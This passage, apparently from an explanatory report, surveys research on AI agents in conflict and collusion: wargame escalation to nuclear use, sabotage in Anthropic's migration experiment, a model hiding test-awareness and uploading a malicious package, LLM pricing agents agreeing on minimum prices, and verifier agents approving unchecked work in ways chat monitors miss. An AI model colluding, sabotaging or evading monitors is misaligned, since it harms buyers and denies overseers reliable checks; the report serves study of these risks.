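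Some of the difference from Payne's 95% comes from counting games instead of decisions. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one nuclear use (1 − 0.98³¹). Differences between the studies' designs could explain the rest of the gap. The models that answered Jensen and colleagues' questions had no opponent responding to them, no territory to lose and no final turn. The two studies also tested mostly different models, although both included GPT-5.2.

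The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This makes it risky to infer a model's character from a few games, and Payne says his 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with statistical confidence.

### Would deployed agents behave the same way?

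The main objection to all these experiments is that researchers built the situations, and agents working in a company may act differently. The objection applies most strongly to role-play. Payne's two leaders loosely follow the American and Soviet sides of the early Cold War, and their profiles describe one as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. When Gemini called its unpredictability a strategic tool, it was partly repeating its brief. In another scenario, the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited this line as a reason to press its advantage.

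Payne replies that a recognisable setting lets models use what they have learned about strategy, and that a wholly unfamiliar one would test something less relevant to policy. He adds that each model played both sides and kept its characteristic style. The three also behaved very differently in the same scenarios. This is good evidence that the Cold War framing did not determine everything, but it could still have pushed all three towards violence by different amounts.

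Jensen and colleagues tested one such push by adding sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This significantly raised the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. Across all models, the share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

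A fixed list of options can also create conflict by leaving out the compromise. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 answers proposed conditional cooperation, which is close to the commitment that solves the prisoner's dilemma.

This criticism applies less to Anthropic's migration experiment. The agents had an ordinary programming job and working tools, and nobody asked them to play a rival. The artificial features were the three incompatible instructions and the control each agent had over the shared machine. Restricting the agents' permissions would prevent much of the sabotage. The experiment also did not measure how often such instructions conflict in practice, and Reid and colleagues found that firms in mid-2026 seldom linked their agents on purpose.

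Artificial settings can also make agents look more peaceful than they are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model often recognises when it is being tested, and does not always say so. If it recognised the migration task as a test, it may have settled more readily than it would in real work. The *System Card* also reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicates awareness that these actions are transgressive.

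A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that Claude had tended to ignore or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. In the incident that worried the company most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. This incident makes it harder to dismiss sabotage in an experiment on the grounds that the model may have thought nothing was real. It is not evidence of conflict in deployment, because no agents were fighting each other.

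## How agents with a common interest keep up collusion

Colluding agents succeed in cooperating, which agents in conflict fail to do. How hard it is to collude depends on the kind of interest the agents share.

### Rivals and partners

Most collusion takes place between rivals who hold back from competing, but Hammond and colleagues note that agents with complementary interests can also collude. Rival shops face the prisoner's dilemma, so a high price will last only if something makes undercutting unprofitable, which economists call enforcement.

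Agents that earn a joint reward can keep colluding without repeated dealings or the threat of punishment. If a coding agent and its lenient checker each earn 1 point whenever a task counts as finished, the checker gains a point by passing faulty code even if the two never work together again, so the coder has no reason to watch or punish it. The collusion fails only if an agent doesn't notice that breaking the rules raises its reward, or has another goal that stops it.

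The company can break up this partnership by changing the rewards. If the checker earned 2 points for every real fault it reported, it would gain by rejecting faulty code. The coder would then have to bribe or threaten the checker to keep it quiet, so the two would face the same problem as the rival shops. But someone else has to confirm that the faults are real, and a badly designed reward can create a new common interest. If the coder still earned its point after a quick repair, both agents would gain when the coder planted faults for the checker to find.

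### The price-cutter's calculation

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive the condition under which rivals can keep a price high. In their simplest case, n sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers choose the cheapest. Let π be the profit that a monopolist would earn in each period. If all the sellers charge the monopoly price and split the profit equally, each earns π/n per period. A seller that charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns almost all of π, but only once. From the next period on, the sellers no longer trust one another, so they all sell at cost and make no profit.

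The choice depends on how much the sellers care about later profits. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight they put on the next period, so that a dollar then counts as δ dollars now, a dollar one period later as δ², and so on. Keeping to the high price is worth

π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)).

Undercutting is worth π. Keeping to the high price is at least as good if 1 / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which means

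δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The weight δ must therefore be at least 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. Suppose the monopoly profit is $100 a day and δ is 0.6. With two sellers, keeping to the high price is worth 50 / 0.4 = $125 to each, more than the $100 from undercutting. With three, it is worth 33.3 / 0.4 = $83, less than the $100, so collusion fails. Adding a seller makes collusion harder because each seller has a smaller share to lose and more customers to win from the others.

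If the shares are unequal, a seller with share s needs a weight of at least 1 − s. The smallest seller therefore has the strongest reason to cheat. In a market split 80 to 20, the smaller seller needs a weight of at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 in an even split.

Meeting the condition makes collusion possible, but sellers may still compete. Selling at cost in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory is little help in predicting which equilibrium an industry will reach. In experiments by Bruttel, collusion became less likely when the threshold was higher. This suggests that how far δ lies above the threshold matters in practice, although it makes no difference in standard theory.

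### Patience, visibility and punishment

Impatience is seldom the main obstacle to collusion among sellers that change their prices often. At 5% annual interest, a dollar tomorrow is worth about $0.9999 today. The formula implies that more than 7,000 sellers could collude at that rate if they set prices daily. That is hardly plausible, so something else must usually prevent collusion in large markets.

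Collusion depends on patience because, as *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) points out, no punishment works on a firm that does not care about future profits. An agent that considers only today's sales has nothing to lose by undercutting, and neither does one that knows it is on its last day in the market.

Frequent price changes help collusion because they let rivals respond sooner. If two sellers fix their prices for T periods at a time, a cheater keeps the whole market for T periods, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.5<sup>1/T</sup>. The required monthly weight is 0.5 for sellers that set prices once a month and 0.94 for sellers that set them once a year. Software that changes prices every few minutes makes the delay before rivals respond very short. Buyers can lengthen this delay by ordering rarely and in large quantities. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government's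 bulk purchases of vaccines, which gave each bidder more to gain by undercutting and delayed any retaliation.

Sellers also have to notice when someone cheats. This is easy if prices are posted on a website and harder if each customer receives a private quote. Ivaldi and colleagues describe two sellers that can't see each other's prices or sales, in a market where demand sometimes vanishes for a period. A seller that loses all its customers can't tell whether demand vanished or its rival undercut it. If it always assumed that demand had vanished, the rival could cheat freely. The sellers therefore have to start a price war whenever one of them sells nothing, even if neither cheated.

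The price war must last long enough to make cheating unprofitable, but any longer than that wastes profit. If δ is 0.9 and demand vanishes in one period out of ten, a war of one period is too short and a war of two periods is enough. If demand vanishes more than half the time, even an endless war would not deter cheating. An outsider who sees prices collapse for a while and then recover may therefore be seeing collusion work as intended.

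A punishment must cost the cheater more than it gained by cheating, and the other sellers must be willing to carry it out. A permanent return to selling at cost meets the second requirement, because once everyone else does so, no seller can gain by charging more. Harsher punishments may also hurt the punisher, which makes them hard to believe for the same reason as an extortionist's threat. Some firms have apparently been willing to accept that harm. In one European case, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete directly with the ships of a targeted company.

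New sellers weaken the punishment for cheating because they reduce the future profits a cheater would lose. If an outsider enters in half of all future periods and pushes the price down to cost, the threshold for two sellers rises from 0.5 to 0.67. This may matter a great deal for AI agents, because if anyone can set up a competing shop with its own agent within a day, collusion among the existing shops will be hard to keep up.

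### Collusion without an agreement

Explicit collusion makes several of these problems easier to solve. Sellers that talk to each other can settle on a price, divide the market and define what counts as cheating. They can also share sales figures to avoid starting a price war over a bad month. In tacit collusion, each seller has to infer all this from what the others do. Ivaldi and colleagues ask, for example, whether a Christmas promotion would break an unspoken understanding to keep prices high. They suggest that "tacit coordination" might be a better legal term for tacit collusion.

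The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion is less clear for AI agents. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents may communicate very differently from humans, and that their decisions can also become correlated through a common cause. If agents also hide their signals, explicit collusion can look tacit to an observer.

A pricing program can also learn to collude without anyone intending it. Many such programs use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. The usual method in research on pricing is Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, describes a standard version in which each of two sellers chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the last pair of prices they charged. For each of the 225 possible pairs, the program estimates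 the long-run profit from each of its 15 prices, so the table has 3,375 entries.

At first, the programs choose many prices at random to find out how much profit each one brings. They cannot learn to collude then, because a rival that picks prices at random doesn't punish undercutting. As the randomness fades, each program's prices start to depend on what the other charged. If A tends to respond to a low price with a low price of its own, B's estimate of the profit from undercutting falls, and B undercuts less often. If B then keeps its price high as long as A does, A also comes to estimate that a high price is more profitable. The pair now behaves like a cartel that punishes cheaters, although the table contains only prices and profits, and each owner asked only for profit. Several experiments have produced such pairs.

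### Are high prices without punishment collusion?

Programs can also end up charging high prices without learning to punish anyone. Many economists, among them Joseph Harrington, do not call this collusion, because they think collusion requires a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting prices. Without such a scheme, a firm that keeps its price high is making a mistake that a better competitor could exploit. Programs can make this mistake because they explore too little or because their experiments happen to coincide. They may also match each other's prices simply because they are identical.

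Frick tests for punishment directly. He stops both programs from learning, forces one to undercut the other for a single period and then lets them continue. He counts the other's response as effective punishment if undercutting reduces the first program's total profit. This happened in 36% of the cases he tested. In the rest, undercutting raised the first program's profit, though usually by only a few hundredths of a percent.

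Passing the test does not prove collusion either. Early in training, when prices were close to the competitive level, 41% of the deviations were unprofitable, perhaps because undercutting can gain little at such prices. A finding of collusion therefore requires both high prices and effective punishment. The result also depends on how much weight the test gives to later profits. Frick used a discount factor of 0.95 to allow comparison with earlier work, but his programs maximised their average profit without discounting later profits.

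*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) challenges the view that high prices must come from either threats or mistakes. It studies two sellers. The first uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns at least about as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices the second seller actually charged. The second chooses its prices at random from a fixed distribution and never reacts to the first, so it cannot make threats.

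A simple example shows how this can raise prices. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and one customer arrives each day, who will pay up to $10 and buys from the cheaper seller. The fixed seller charges $10 on a random half of the days and $4.90 on the others. The learner can charge $4.89 and sell every day, or charge $9.99 and sell only on the days when its rival charges $10. The higher price earns slightly more, about $5.00 a day on average, so the learner settles on it. The fixed seller sells on its $4.90 days and earns an average of $2.45 a day. Customers pay about $7.45 on average, whereas ordinary price competition would have driven the price almost to zero.

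The fixed seller gives up sales on half the days because, if it charged the same price every day, the learner would undercut it by a cent and take all its customers. By charging a low price often enough, it teaches the learner that a moderate discount isn't worth offering. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that such a pairing gives both sellers a substantial part of the monopoly revenue, and their calculations suggest that prices reach at least about 74% of the monopoly level. Some no-regret algorithms can be paired with a fixed distribution of prices so that neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm. The researchers conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats.

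Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that this is not collusion, because collusion requires both sellers to be complicit. He argues that the learner is doing only what any good pricing program should do when its customers' behaviour follows a stable pattern, and that it would choose the same price if the pattern had nothing to do with a rival. Hartline also rejects the claim that the fixed seller behaves reasonably. He defines competitive prices as those that form an equilibrium when the sellers meet only once, and regards strategies that exploit repeated play as what regulators need to curb.

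*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the word more broadly, applying "algorithmic collusion" to any price above the competitive level, though it acknowledges a narrower sense in which several firms jointly keep the price up. The broad use makes some sense, since customers lose as much from a high price whatever caused it. But if collusion means cooperation between agents that were supposed to compete, Hartline is right about the word, because the learner in the example isn't cooperating with anyone.

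The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. Delaying information about rivals' prices would make cheating harder to punish, but it would not affect a fixed seller that never looks at its rival's prices. Searching either program for threats would find nothing. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that in their simplest market, prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms. A regulator might therefore require every seller to use such an algorithm. Hartline argues for regulating both sellers that manipulate the market and sellers that price naively, because a regulator may struggle to tell them apart, but he warns that doing so may be difficult in practice.

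### What competition law forbids

For more than a century, US law has banned backroom deals and relied on competition to keep prices fair, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, therefore applies only if firms have made an agreement. One reason is that every sensible firm looks at its rivals' prices before setting its own, and a court can hardly order firms to ignore what they have seen. As a result, explicit price-fixing is illegal, while tacit collusion can be legal even if it leads to the same prices. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), early legal work on the subject concluded that tacit collusion by autonomous algorithms does not violate the Act.

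Recent US cases have mostly concerned rivals that use the same pricing software. Plaintiffs describe these arrangements as "hub-and-spoke" conspiracies, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels To Proceed* explains that plaintiffs must also show a "rim", an agreement among the customers. Buying the same product is not enough to prove one. Courts are more willing to infer an agreement if each firm supplied confidential data knowing that the software would combine it with its rivals' data to recommend prices.

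Two federal appeals courts ruled differently on the same hotel software because of this distinction. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas hotels because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the software pooled confidential data. On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed a similar case against Atlantic City casino hotels to proceed. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* reports that the plaintiffs in that case alleged that the software used the hotels' private data and that the hotels accepted about 90% of its recommendations. The court did not decide whether these allegations were true, and it stressed that pricing algorithms are not inherently unlawful.

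The US Justice Department takes a broad view of what counts as an agreement. In its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, it maintains that it needs no evidence of a backroom deal or direct communication between competitors, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*. The law firm Patterson Belknap describes a settlement in which RealPage agreed that its software may use competitors' data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. This limits the sharing of current information and makes it harder to spot a landlord that lowers its rents. But Doane, Froeb and colleagues point out that RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, that no court found a violation, and that whether the software raised rents is still an open question.

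These cases do not settle what happens when rival firms use separate programs that share no data and learn on their own to keep prices high. The firms have not knowingly joined anything, so a theory based on pooled data does not apply to them. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* reviews several proposals for addressing this problem. Harrington favours examining the programs' code and testing how they respond, while Hartline and colleagues propose a statistical test of the prices the programs set. Other proposals would restrict the data that algorithms can use.

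Some legislators would go further and ban pricing algorithms or all communication between them. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) warns that such bans could backfire by also excluding algorithms that find competitive prices.

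## What experiments and markets show about collusion by AI agents

Economists first saw pricing programs learn to collude in simulated markets. In the best-known experiment, from 2020, Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs compete on price. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, punish a rival that undercut them, and then return to the high price. But Frick's tests showed that high prices do not always come with effective punishment.

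Assad and colleagues (2024) studied a real market, German petrol stations, and found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If the software had merely helped a station judge demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The programs therefore seem to have been responding to each other, although higher margins alone do not show whether they punished price cuts.

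Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, write that programs like Q-learning are hard to use in business because they need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. A language model comes already trained, and a company can have it set prices by writing a few paragraphs of instructions. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, note that such deployments are too recent to have produced much public data, so the evidence on language models comes from experiments.

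### Two language models in one market

Fish and colleagues reused the simulated market from 2020. Each seller's product costs 1 to make, and seller i chooses a price p<sub>i</sub>. Its share of the potential customers is

e<sup>(2 − p<sub>i</sub>)/0.25</sup> / (1 + Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>(2 − p<sub>j</sub>)/0.25</sup>),

where the sum runs over all sellers. A cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them, because the products differ slightly. The 1 in the denominator stands for people who buy nothing.

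With two sellers, the competitive price, which is the equilibrium if they compete only once, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.92. With 100 potential customers, each seller earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price and 33.7 at the monopoly price. If one cuts its price to 1.65 while the other stays at 1.92, the price-cutter earns 41.0 and the other 19.7, so the sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

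Each seller in the main experiment was an instance of GPT-4 instructed to maximise its firm's long-run profit. In every period, it received the recent history of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program, and the two sellers could not exchange messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports 21 runs of 300 periods for each of two versions of the instructions. One version ended by stressing that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other mentioned that charging less than a competitor can increase sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level.

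Fish and colleagues tested whether concern about price wars kept prices high. They reset runs to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with text from other runs about avoiding a price war. The agents then charged substantially more. Agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival charged a low price, and the effect faded over several periods. This pattern is consistent with punishment, but it is weaker evidence than Frick's experiments with forced price cuts.

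Garra repeated the experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version of the instructions again produced higher prices than the second. Under the first version, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. Under the second, the average price was below the competitive level. Unlike the earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.1 therefore set high prices under only one of the two versions.

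Anthropic's pricing game of August 2026 had more sellers, between three and eight agents, and some experiments let them talk to each other. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit on goods that cost it 10 wholesale. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

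When the agents had no direct channel, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices do not prove it, because sellers of similar goods that compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to 10. How much buyers lost depends on how far above 10 the agents settled, and Anthropic doesn't report the price levels or the number of runs.

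### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues tested whether collusion survives when the sellers differ. They used the same market with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ran each condition ten times for up to 1,000 periods. Two patient agents, told to give the next period's profit a weight of 0.95, settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. Two agents told to consider only current profit settled at the competitive price. When a patient agent faced an impatient one, the average price was 1.62, or 10% above the competitive price.

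The direction of this last result fits the theory of repeated games, in which collusion lasts only if both sellers are patient. But the theory predicts that collusion will disappear, not fall by half. The remaining 10% may not be collusion. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The demand formula implies that the impatient agent would have earned only about 1% more by charging 1.55, so it could easily have missed that better price.

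Unequal information had a similar effect. When only one agent could see its rival's past prices, the average price was 1.58, or 7% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues explain this with a model in which a seller detects a rival's price cut with probability ρ. In the two-seller example above, undercutting brings a gain of 41.0 − 33.7 = 7.3 once, and detection costs 33.7 − 22.3 = 11.4 in every later period. Their condition for keeping to the monopoly price then becomes

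δ ≥ 7.3 / (7.3 + 11.4ρ).

A weight δ of 0.39 on the next period is enough to sustain collusion if the rival notices every price cut, but the weight must be at least 0.76 if it notices only one in five.

Adding sellers also made collusion harder, though by less than Keppo and colleagues report. They report price rises of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but they measured every rise against the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers join the market, and Lee puts it at 1.33 for four sellers. The table uses the demand formula to calculate the competitive price for each market size.

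| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Rise above competitive price | Share of the way to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 26% |

Three agents reached the full monopoly price. Five agents never settled on a stable price, but their lowest price in the last period of each run averaged 1.51, so buyers still paid at least 15% more than under competition. The time to settle rose from 195 periods with two agents to 542 with four.

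Collusion weakened most when a language model competed against a Q-learning program. Prices were 2% above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8% if it continued, and they never stabilised. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of program cannot interpret each other's signals, and that buyers could be protected if sellers use a variety of algorithms. They cite the petrol stations as support, because margins rose there only when both competitors had adopted software. But two stations that both use pricing software may use different programs.

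The pairing may also have failed because the Q-learning program had trained against another Q-learning program. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) cites research showing that such programs stop colluding when they face a new rival, because each has adapted to its training partner. A Q-learning program from a separate training run might therefore have disrupted collusion as much as a language model did.

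A check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also weakens the case that collusion is fragile. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. Differences in patience lowered the price to 2.00, and differences in information lowered it to 2.09. Keppo and colleagues predicted that prices would fall in both cases, but both remained above the monopoly price. Each condition had only five runs.

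### Markets with several language models

Lee tested the kind of model mix that is likely when shops buy pricing assistants from different vendors. Four sellers ran on the cheapest models from four developers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. The sellers had the same instructions and information and could not communicate. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

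The table shows the average profit over the last 50 periods on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. All four sellers used the same model in the diagonal cells, while in the other cells two sellers used one model and two used another.

| | Gemini | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini** | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| **Claude** | | 0.79 | 0.33 | −0.04 |
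| **DeepSeek** | | | 0.24 | −0.11 |
| **GPT** | | | | −0.15 |

A negative value can mean that prices were so high that they hurt the sellers. With four GPT sellers, the average price was 2.62, above the monopoly price of 2.05, and so many customers stopped buying that profits fell below the competitive level. Buyers were also worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference small enough to be chance. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of any model, and stopped cutting its price at a higher level than the others. Markets that combined it with Claude or DeepSeek were more profitable than the average of the two models' single-model markets. With one seller of each model, the index fell to 0.02. This drop is the most reliable of the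 mixing effects, but it is significant in only one of Lee's two tests after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT also kept markets from settling. Prices stabilised in 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers and in 102 of 120 without them.

Lee's results are compatible with those of Keppo and colleagues, who found that differences in sellers' goals, data or type of algorithm disrupted collusion the most. When they instead paired a large language model with a smaller one of 14 billion parameters, the price stayed 21% above the competitive level, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle. Neither study suggests that buyers are protected merely because two sellers use different language models.

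The studies differ more on the effect of the number of sellers. With four sellers, Keppo's agents needed hundreds of periods to reach a moderate price, while Lee's Claude agents typically settled on a price within 15 periods and captured most of the monopoly gain. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to the risk of collusion unless one also knows which models they use.

The two studies also differ on which model gains. In a typical run of Keppo's experiment, the larger model first held the price up and later undercut the smaller one slightly, charging 1.75 against 1.80. In Lee's markets, the model that held the price up gained the least of the three that colluded. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, and that six-cent difference shifted about a quarter of the gain from collusion to DeepSeek. Lee points out that a regulator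 looking for the firm that raised the price would find the one that profited least.

Gemini and Claude sellers seldom retaliated. When a rival undercut them after the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. Economists who use Harrington's definition of collusion might regard these high prices as a mistake that DeepSeek exploited. A ban on retaliation would do little in such a market.

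### Approval without evidence

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied pairs of agents with a shared reward in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, which the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita describes in *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują, tym mocniej wykazują*. The agents worked through ten tasks in a row, such as testing Python code or querying a database, and then judged each other's results. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only if it had seen the partner's complete log. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but agents could send at most 200 characters per message and 1,000 per turn, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything.

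The reward favoured approval because the agents were usually right. Cahyono, who later used the same game, explains that an agent earned 10 points for each correct verdict on its partner's work. According to Rzeczpospolita, the agents solved 85% to 94% of the tasks correctly. If a partner is right 90% of the time, approving everything earns an average of 9 points per verdict, while rejecting everything earns 1.

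Both accounts report that collusion appeared in 94% of the task sequences, across ten models. Rzeczpospolita adds that both agents approved without the required evidence in 66% of all rounds and that collusion became the norm in 79% of cases. Cahyono gives neither figure, so the newspaper is the only source for them.

The models reached this point in different ways. Rzeczpospolita reports that in 90% of trials with Gemini-3.7-Flash, the agents openly agreed to approve each other's work. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents usually stopped following the rule without discussing it. Monitoring only the chat would have caught most of the Gemini cases but missed most of the Claude ones.

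Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, found the opposite problem with monitoring messages, in that agents often wrote plans to collude and then took harmless actions. They gave two members of a team a private channel while the whole team worked towards a joint score, and most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude. Their example of unprompted collusion is also mild, with one agent claiming a poster-copying job and suggesting that the other do something else to avoid duplication.

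It is debatable whether the approvals in Shi, Zhang and Yang's game count as collusion. The agents broke an instruction together and gained by it, but the instruction was impossible to satisfy, and most of the work they approved was correct. Cahyono thinks it was a reasonable adaptation for the agents to start behaving this way, and that the problem is that they continued.

### What ends collusion once it has started

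Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had approved each other's work in two episodes. He saved the complete history at that point and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time, so any difference between the continuations was unlikely to come from how the collusion had begun. He used 15 saved histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents approved without the required log.

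| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward ends, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward ends, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
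| Reward continues, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |

Pairs that had received no reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to sustain it. The penalty had little effect unless a message explained it, perhaps because it only cancelled the 10 points for a correct approval, and a larger penalty might have had more effect.

Once the reward had ended, replacing one agent seemed to work only because the newcomer refused to approve anything. The remaining agent still approved unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to approve unverified work too. Collusion emerged within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs with one new agent, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs started colluding so quickly that an experienced partner made no difference.

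Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs when the replacement agent ran on a different model. An operator that replaced one colluding agent with a different model would therefore often see collusion again, as long as the reward and the other agent's memory remained.

The most reliable remedy was to remove the cause of the collusion. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit through the channel and planted faults in one agent's work. Agents that had been colluding approved only 2 of 135 faulty results. Unlike the lenient checker in the earlier example, which gained by passing bad code, these agents were rewarded for correct verdicts. They therefore shared an interest in approving work without evidence, but not in approving faulty work.

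The study probably overstates how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. Its agents also kept their entire history in context. Agents that work from summaries might stop colluding sooner, or continue if the summary recorded that approval without a log was acceptable.

### Textbook answers and prompt wording

These agents may be recalling how to collude from their training rather than reasoning it out from the market. Language models are trained on textbooks about pricing, and the market from 2020 is a standard one in published research. Keppo and colleagues deliberately leave open which explanation is right, since buyers pay the high price in both cases.

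Some of Lee's results support the sceptic. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model, which looks more like a habit than a calculation. In 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, the price then stayed at 3.00, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents nevertheless called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, without having checked whether it was profitable.

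Other tests show that models can do more than recite their training text. Keppo and colleagues gave their model the formulas for a market, with unusual numbers so that it could not rely on familiar ones, and it came within 5% of the correct price in at least 42 of 50 trials. It also found a monopolist's best price by trial and error when the demand formula was hidden. But neither test involved collusion, so a model that prices competently could still avoid starting a price war because of text it was trained on.

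The wording of the instructions also matters. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient agents lowered their price from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive price. They gave up profits they could have earned without colluding. Garra's warning, by contrast, reduced high prices without eliminating them. Cahyono cites a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which a rule against collusion was unreliable when it appeared only in the prompt but worked when the researchers enforced it.

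Prompt wording cannot explain all of these results. Lee's four models received the same instructions, but their single-model markets ranged from −0.15 to 0.79 on the profit scale. In the verification game, the agents colluded by violating an instruction. They had also been told to maximise their reward, so they may have been following one instruction at the expense of another. But when Cahyono removed that objective from the prompts of GPT-6-Luna pairs after the reward had ended, the pairs still approved each other's work in 59% of episodes, about as often as they did with the objective.

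A firm could add a sentence to its prompt that might lower prices, but it has little reason to give up the profit, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether the sentence was there. Garra also tried two remedies that do not depend on the seller's wording. With the wording that had produced the highest prices, deducting the damages a firm could expect to pay for overcharging brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a new competitor that set its prices at random lowered them further, to below the competitive level for a market with such an entrant.

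## Why agents built on one model make the same mistakes

Agents that run on the same base model make the same errors because they are nearly the same, so shared errors can arise without any conflict or collusion between them.

### What copies share and where they differ

Every instance of a base model uses the same weights, the numbers set during training. The instances therefore share everything the model learned from its training data, including false beliefs, and they have the same gaps in knowledge. They also share the preferences the model learned when its developer trained it to give answers people rate highly. If one company runs them, they often have the same instructions, tools and documents too.

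Agents built on one model differ only in their contexts and by chance. Chance enters because the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software then uses these probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls this draw. At zero, the software always takes the most probable word, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable words more often.

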